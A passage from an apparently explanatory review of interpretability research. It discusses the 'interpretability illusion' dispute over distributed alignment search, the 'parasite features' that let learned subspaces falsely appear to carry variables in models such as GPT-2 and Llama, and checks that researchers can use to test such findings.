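| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The readable part of a direction is what remains after removing everything that cannot affect later computation. The feed-forward layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space cannot affect anything later. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so for those directions Makelov and colleagues kept the part that three of the later attention heads can read.

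Copying all the feed-forward neurons slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, but copying a single direction cut the preference by almost half. Removing the unreadable part of the direction eliminated most of this effect. In the residual stream, the three kinds of swap had similar effects, and Makelov and colleagues accept the direction DAS found there as faithful.

They found a feed-forward direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so training isn't needed to produce one. They expect such a direction in most feed-forward layers between two components that pass information about a variable, because the layer's input already separates the two cases and its output can affect whatever direction the later component reads.

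### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later computation ignores, so a faithful representation may include some of those directions.

To show this, they apply the readable-part test to H₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept in the small network. The output depends only on 2H₂ + H₃, so the readable part of H₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

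The result depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as the original code does, removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger. But the diagonal direction then passes the test too, because this network's output reads only one direction, so every direction that affects it has the same readable part after rescaling. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than H₃ does. Either way, the test fails to single out the illusory direction in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the readable part has many dimensions.

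We can also describe the small network using P = (H₁ + H₂)/√2 and Q = (H₁ − H₂)/√2. The output is then √2P − √2Q + H₃, which on an ordinary run is x − x + x. Copying P from the source gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and copying H₃ gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. In this description, the network holds three copies of the number, two of which cancel out, and the diagonal direction P is as real as H₃.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and admit it is hard to define the true explanation, but they think cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2. The direction also appears with random weights, and it would be surprising if every feed-forward layer between two communicating components held a pair of signals that cancelled.

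Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. GPT-2 gets the task right more than 90% of the time, so they read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. The preference score can mislead, since a fall in the correct name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as losing about half the preference. In their own experiments, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward neurons.

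Makelov and colleagues had defended the preference score by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer. Three components with an effect this size would be enough to change the answer.

A second experiment in the 2023 paper changed the facts a model gave, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that the experiment trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction matches an algorithm that just returns the source's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts.

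The objection about IIA seems right for causal abstraction, since anyone who required a high IIA would have rejected the feed-forward direction. The result with random weights is harder to dismiss. Given both the objection and this result, it is still unclear whether a linear search can reach a high score with a variable that the network does not use.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a more general way for this to happen. It needs two directions in a layer's activation space:

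- A discriminative direction separates the inputs by some property. The coordinate along it is above a positive threshold for every input with the property, and below minus that threshold for every input without it.
- A steering direction controls some property of the output. The network gives one kind of answer whenever the coordinate along it is above a threshold, and the other kind whenever the coordinate is below minus that threshold.

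An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move activations along a steering direction, even though the two directions are causally independent in the network.

Sutter and colleagues leave "causally independent" partly informal because it is hard to define for a neural network. They offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient. In the data, the two directions should concern unrelated things, such as the gender of a subject and the number of a verb. In the activations, moving along the discriminative direction should not shift the point on the steering direction at which the output changes. Neither condition is necessary. For example, two directions may represent related concepts that the network processes separately.

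### Gender that seems to control number

Suppose a network stores a subject's gender in one coordinate, as −3 for masculine and +3 for feminine, but never uses this coordinate. A second coordinate stores grammatical number, and the network uses a plural verb if this coordinate is positive and a singular verb if it is negative. All the subjects in our test are singular, so the second coordinate is always −1.

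Under the proposed algorithm, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "the man next to the counter" should continue with "is" and "the woman next to the counter" with "are". This rule is plainly wrong for English, and the network doesn't follow it.

We now swap along the diagonal between the two coordinates, with a masculine base and a feminine source. The source minus the base is (6, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (3, 3). Adding this component to the base, (−3, −1), gives (0, 2). The number coordinate has changed from −1 to +2, so the verb becomes plural, as the algorithm predicts.

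| Base | Source | Gender and number after the swap | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine | masculine | (−3, −1) | singular | singular |
| masculine | feminine | (0, 2) | plural | plural |
| feminine | masculine | (0, −4) | singular | singular |
| feminine | feminine | (3, −1) | singular | plural |

The last row fails, and no alignment map could correct it, because the intervention changes nothing when base and source have the same activations. If the four combinations are equally common, the IIA is 75%.

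The definition of abstraction in *Parasite Features*, like the one in Sutter and colleagues' 2025 paper, requires the algorithm's output to match the network's on every untouched input. On "the woman next to the counter", this network outputs "is" and the algorithm does not, so the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network, even though swapping gender controls the verb.

A similar case does meet the requirement. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly. One coordinate, which the rest of the network doesn't use, is +3 when the ones digits produce a carry and −3 when they don't. A second coordinate is 0 in every ordinary run, but the network would add 10 to its answer if this coordinate were above 2 and subtract 10 if it were below −2.

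Swapping along the diagonal leaves the second coordinate at 0 if both the base and the source have a carry or neither does. The second coordinate becomes 3 if only the source has a carry and −3 if only the base has one. Every swap and every ordinary run then gives the sum that the carrying algorithm predicts, so a rotation has reached an IIA of 100% with a coordinate that plays no part in how the network adds.

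### When linear maps and rotations can do this

Sutter and colleagues' first theorem concerns invertible linear maps, which can read along one direction, amplify the result and write it along another. Suppose gender in the agreement example were stored as −0.1 and +0.1. The diagonal swap would then raise number by only 0.1. But a linear map can multiply the gender difference of 0.2 by 15 and add the result to number, which again moves number from −1 to +2.

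Amplification also magnifies differences between inputs of the same class. The factor must be large enough to push any activation past the steering threshold when the classes differ, and small enough that a swap within a class does not cross it. A suitable factor exists if the two directions are not parallel and

gap ÷ spread > (max + t) ÷ 2d.

Here t is the steering threshold and d is the discriminative threshold. The gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary activation and a steering threshold, measured along the steering direction. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. Max is the largest absolute value of the steering coordinate on an ordinary run. The condition can hold even if the two directions have no connection inside the network.

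The second theorem covers rotations. A rotation cannot amplify the difference between the classes, so that difference must already be large. The theorem requires d to be greater than max + t and the spreads along the two directions to add up to less than twice the gap. The original agreement example satisfies both requirements with a steering threshold of 0.5. The printed proof swaps along the difference between the two directions, which steers the output the wrong way, but swapping along their sum gives the intended result.

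Both theorems should also require the network to match the algorithm's output when nothing is swapped. Without this assumption, their conclusion that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network doesn't follow. For swaps within a class, the proofs show only that the output stays the same, and the unchanged output is correct only if the network already matched the algorithm on that input. The agreement example meets the theorems' stated conditions but still fails on feminine subjects.

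### Searching for parasites in language models

Sutter and colleagues tested maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. They swapped the first of these two coordinates and compared the results with those of ordinary rotations that also had a one-dimensional block.

They tried the gender rule on Pythia-1B, which handles real gender and number agreement well. They trained on 400 sentence pairs, tested on 50 others, and made each swap at the last token of the subject. Because several verbs can continue each sentence correctly, they measured how much a swap raised the log odds of the intended verb form instead of using IIA.

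The more flexible maps had strong effects across many layers, and rotations had weaker ones. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best scores were 2.83 for the flexible maps and 2.03 for rotations, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the flexible maps, with best scores of 2.53 and 2.46. Sutter and colleagues don't establish why, but the rotations may have found parasites too. For comparison, a flexible map trained on real number agreement in Pythia-1B scored 4.3.

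The second task is more troubling because a researcher might reasonably expect to find its variable. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and the *MIB* benchmark had proposed that the model might use a variable for carrying the one. Searches using rotations had failed to find that variable.

For example, 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not. If we replace the first sum's carry variable with the second's, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map at the last token of the prompt, using 34,400 pairs of sums. In layer 20, interventions using this map produced the predicted answer on at least 96.6% of new pairs.

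They then trained the same kind of map to shift the answer by a number other than 10. If the shift is 7, the swap above should give 84. Every shift from 1 to 9 also worked at least 96.6% of the time.

Each shift corresponds to an algorithm that gets every ordinary sum right. With a shift of 7, the algorithm subtracts 7 from the sum if there is a carry, stores the result, and later adds 7 back if there is a carry. Llama is very unlikely to be using all ten algorithms at once, so the success with a shift of 10 is weak evidence that Llama uses this coordinate to carry.

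Sutter and colleagues also removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model can add without the subspace. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead left an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials, so the learned subspace may matter slightly more than a random one. Language models sometimes compensate for what is removed, so this test alone cannot prove that the subspace is unused. The test could not be run on the gender rule, because the model doesn't follow that rule.

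A third kind of evidence comes from moving randomly chosen test prompts to points throughout the two-dimensional subspace and recording how the output changes. In both tasks, the two classes of ordinary prompts were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. The ordinary prompts all lay in a region where the output did not change.

For genuine number agreement, singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts lay in the region that produces plural verbs, so a single direction could both separate the prompts and steer the verb. The right angle in the parasitic cases matters less than where the prompts lie, because an invertible linear map can change the angle between two directions but cannot move the prompts from one region to another.

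Finally, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a sentence control how Llama-3.1-8B classified its sentiment. The model labeled sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. A map trained to link entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative" multiplied the odds of the intended label by about 37 on sentences with nouns and adjectives that were not in its training data.

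### How parasites differ from the earlier illusion

Sutter and colleagues regard Makelov and colleagues' illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. In the illusion, later computation does not use the direction that separates the inputs, but a parasite can also rely on a direction that the network uses for another purpose. Gender, for example, helps a model choose between "he" and "she" but not between "is" and "are".

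The steering direction does not have to be dormant either. The direction for grammatical number is active whenever a sentence has a plural subject. A swap can therefore produce activations closer to those the model produces on other inputs. A check that looks only for unusual activations may miss the swap. The two directions also do not have to be perpendicular.

These differences affect how much of Wu and colleagues' reply applies here. That reply defends representations that include unread directions, but a parasite doesn't have to include any. Sutter and colleagues object instead that the swap connects two things that the network keeps separate.

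### Is it a false finding?

Sutter and colleagues call a feature faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's predictions. In their view, matching the algorithm under interventions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

One of their thought experiments is a good argument for the distinction. It adds a neuron to a language model. The neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the new model computes every answer exactly as the old one did. Yet a rotation can now use the neuron to construct an alignment in which gender controls the verb. The neuron cannot have changed how the model chooses verbs, so the new alignment cannot be a discovery about that choice.

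Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that it was never meant to show more than it does. Wu and colleagues say that when IIA is 100%, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform". Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise distinguish implementing an algorithm from explaining behaviour. Under the definition, the network need not ordinarily use the path through which a swap works. The swaps do control the output as predicted, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the network.

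This defence does not help with the gender rule, because the algorithm and the network disagree on untouched inputs. It also does not help with the feed-forward direction in GPT-2, whose IIA was 4.2%. It applies to the network with the unread carry coordinate, which meets the definition exactly, and it applies approximately to the result in Llama.

In those two cases, the claim about what happens after a swap is true, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network uses the coordinate to work out ordinary sums. Researchers usually run these searches to draw that kind of conclusion, so it seems fair to call the result a false finding even when it meets the definition. But finding a parasite doesn't show that the proposed variable is absent. Llama may still compute a carry and store it non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

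### Checks on a learned subspace

Testing on new inputs is necessary but does not expose these failures. The feed-forward direction in GPT-2 kept its effect with new names and templates, and the sentiment map worked on new words. The two directions that a parasite combines can both be general features of the network, so their combination can generalize too.

Comparing the algorithm with the network on ordinary inputs takes almost no compute and is enough to reject the gender rule. But it cannot detect a parasite such as the carry variable, because the algorithm gives the right answer on all of those inputs.

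Removing the part of a direction that later computation cannot read can expose an illusion that depends on that part. This test requires knowing what later computation reads, which is straightforward for a feed-forward layer but not for the residual stream. The test would also miss a parasite whose discriminative direction has some other use.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes comparing each learned effect with the effect of copying the whole activation vector at the same place. This copying involves no training, so its effect cannot come from the search. In the agreement example, copying the whole vector from a feminine source leaves number at −1, whereas the swap along one diagonal raises number by 3 and a swap along the other would lower it by 3.

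They prove that this pattern holds approximately in general. If we split a vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector, as long as the output responds roughly linearly to the change. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector only if swapping the remaining parts moves the output in the opposite direction.

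Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the effect of one-dimensional DAS with that of the whole vector at 18,221 places in six language models with up to a billion parameters. DAS with its usual loss had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them, or about 90%. The usual loss keeps falling as the learned effect grows, even after it exceeds that of the whole vector. When they trained DAS to match the whole vector's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

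Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole vector, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and keep the larger contribution.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this, and don't count any excess as extra evidence that the network uses the place.
3. If copying the whole vector has no clear effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place at all.

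They also suggest repeating each swap with the later attention patterns held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on changing where the model attends. Holding these patterns fixed removed 58% of the total excess inside the networks.

The comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether a direction belongs to the variable. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the diagonal swap has exactly the same effect as copying all three neurons, so the illusion passes. In GPT-2, the residual stream direction that they accept has a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% against 123.6%). The comparison also gives no direct reference for the carry variable, because copying the whole vector from 18 + 11 would copy its answer, 29, when the right answer after the swap is 81.

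The shifts from 1 to 9 suggest a control that does work there. An experimenter can run the same search with implausible algorithms that also give the right answers without interventions. If these align as well as the proposed algorithm, its high IIA is not good evidence for it. If they don't, the search at least distinguished the proposed algorithm from them, though the proposed algorithm could still be wrong.

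Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no component at the same token position can carry information around the swap. This precaution is not enough, because Sutter and colleagues' parasites were all in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also recommend tracing which parts of the model write to a direction and which read from it.

They did this for their own residual stream direction. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that record the order of the names write to this direction, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the later heads attend. This is direct evidence that the model uses the direction on ordinary inputs, but they could collect it only because earlier researchers had worked out which heads perform the task.
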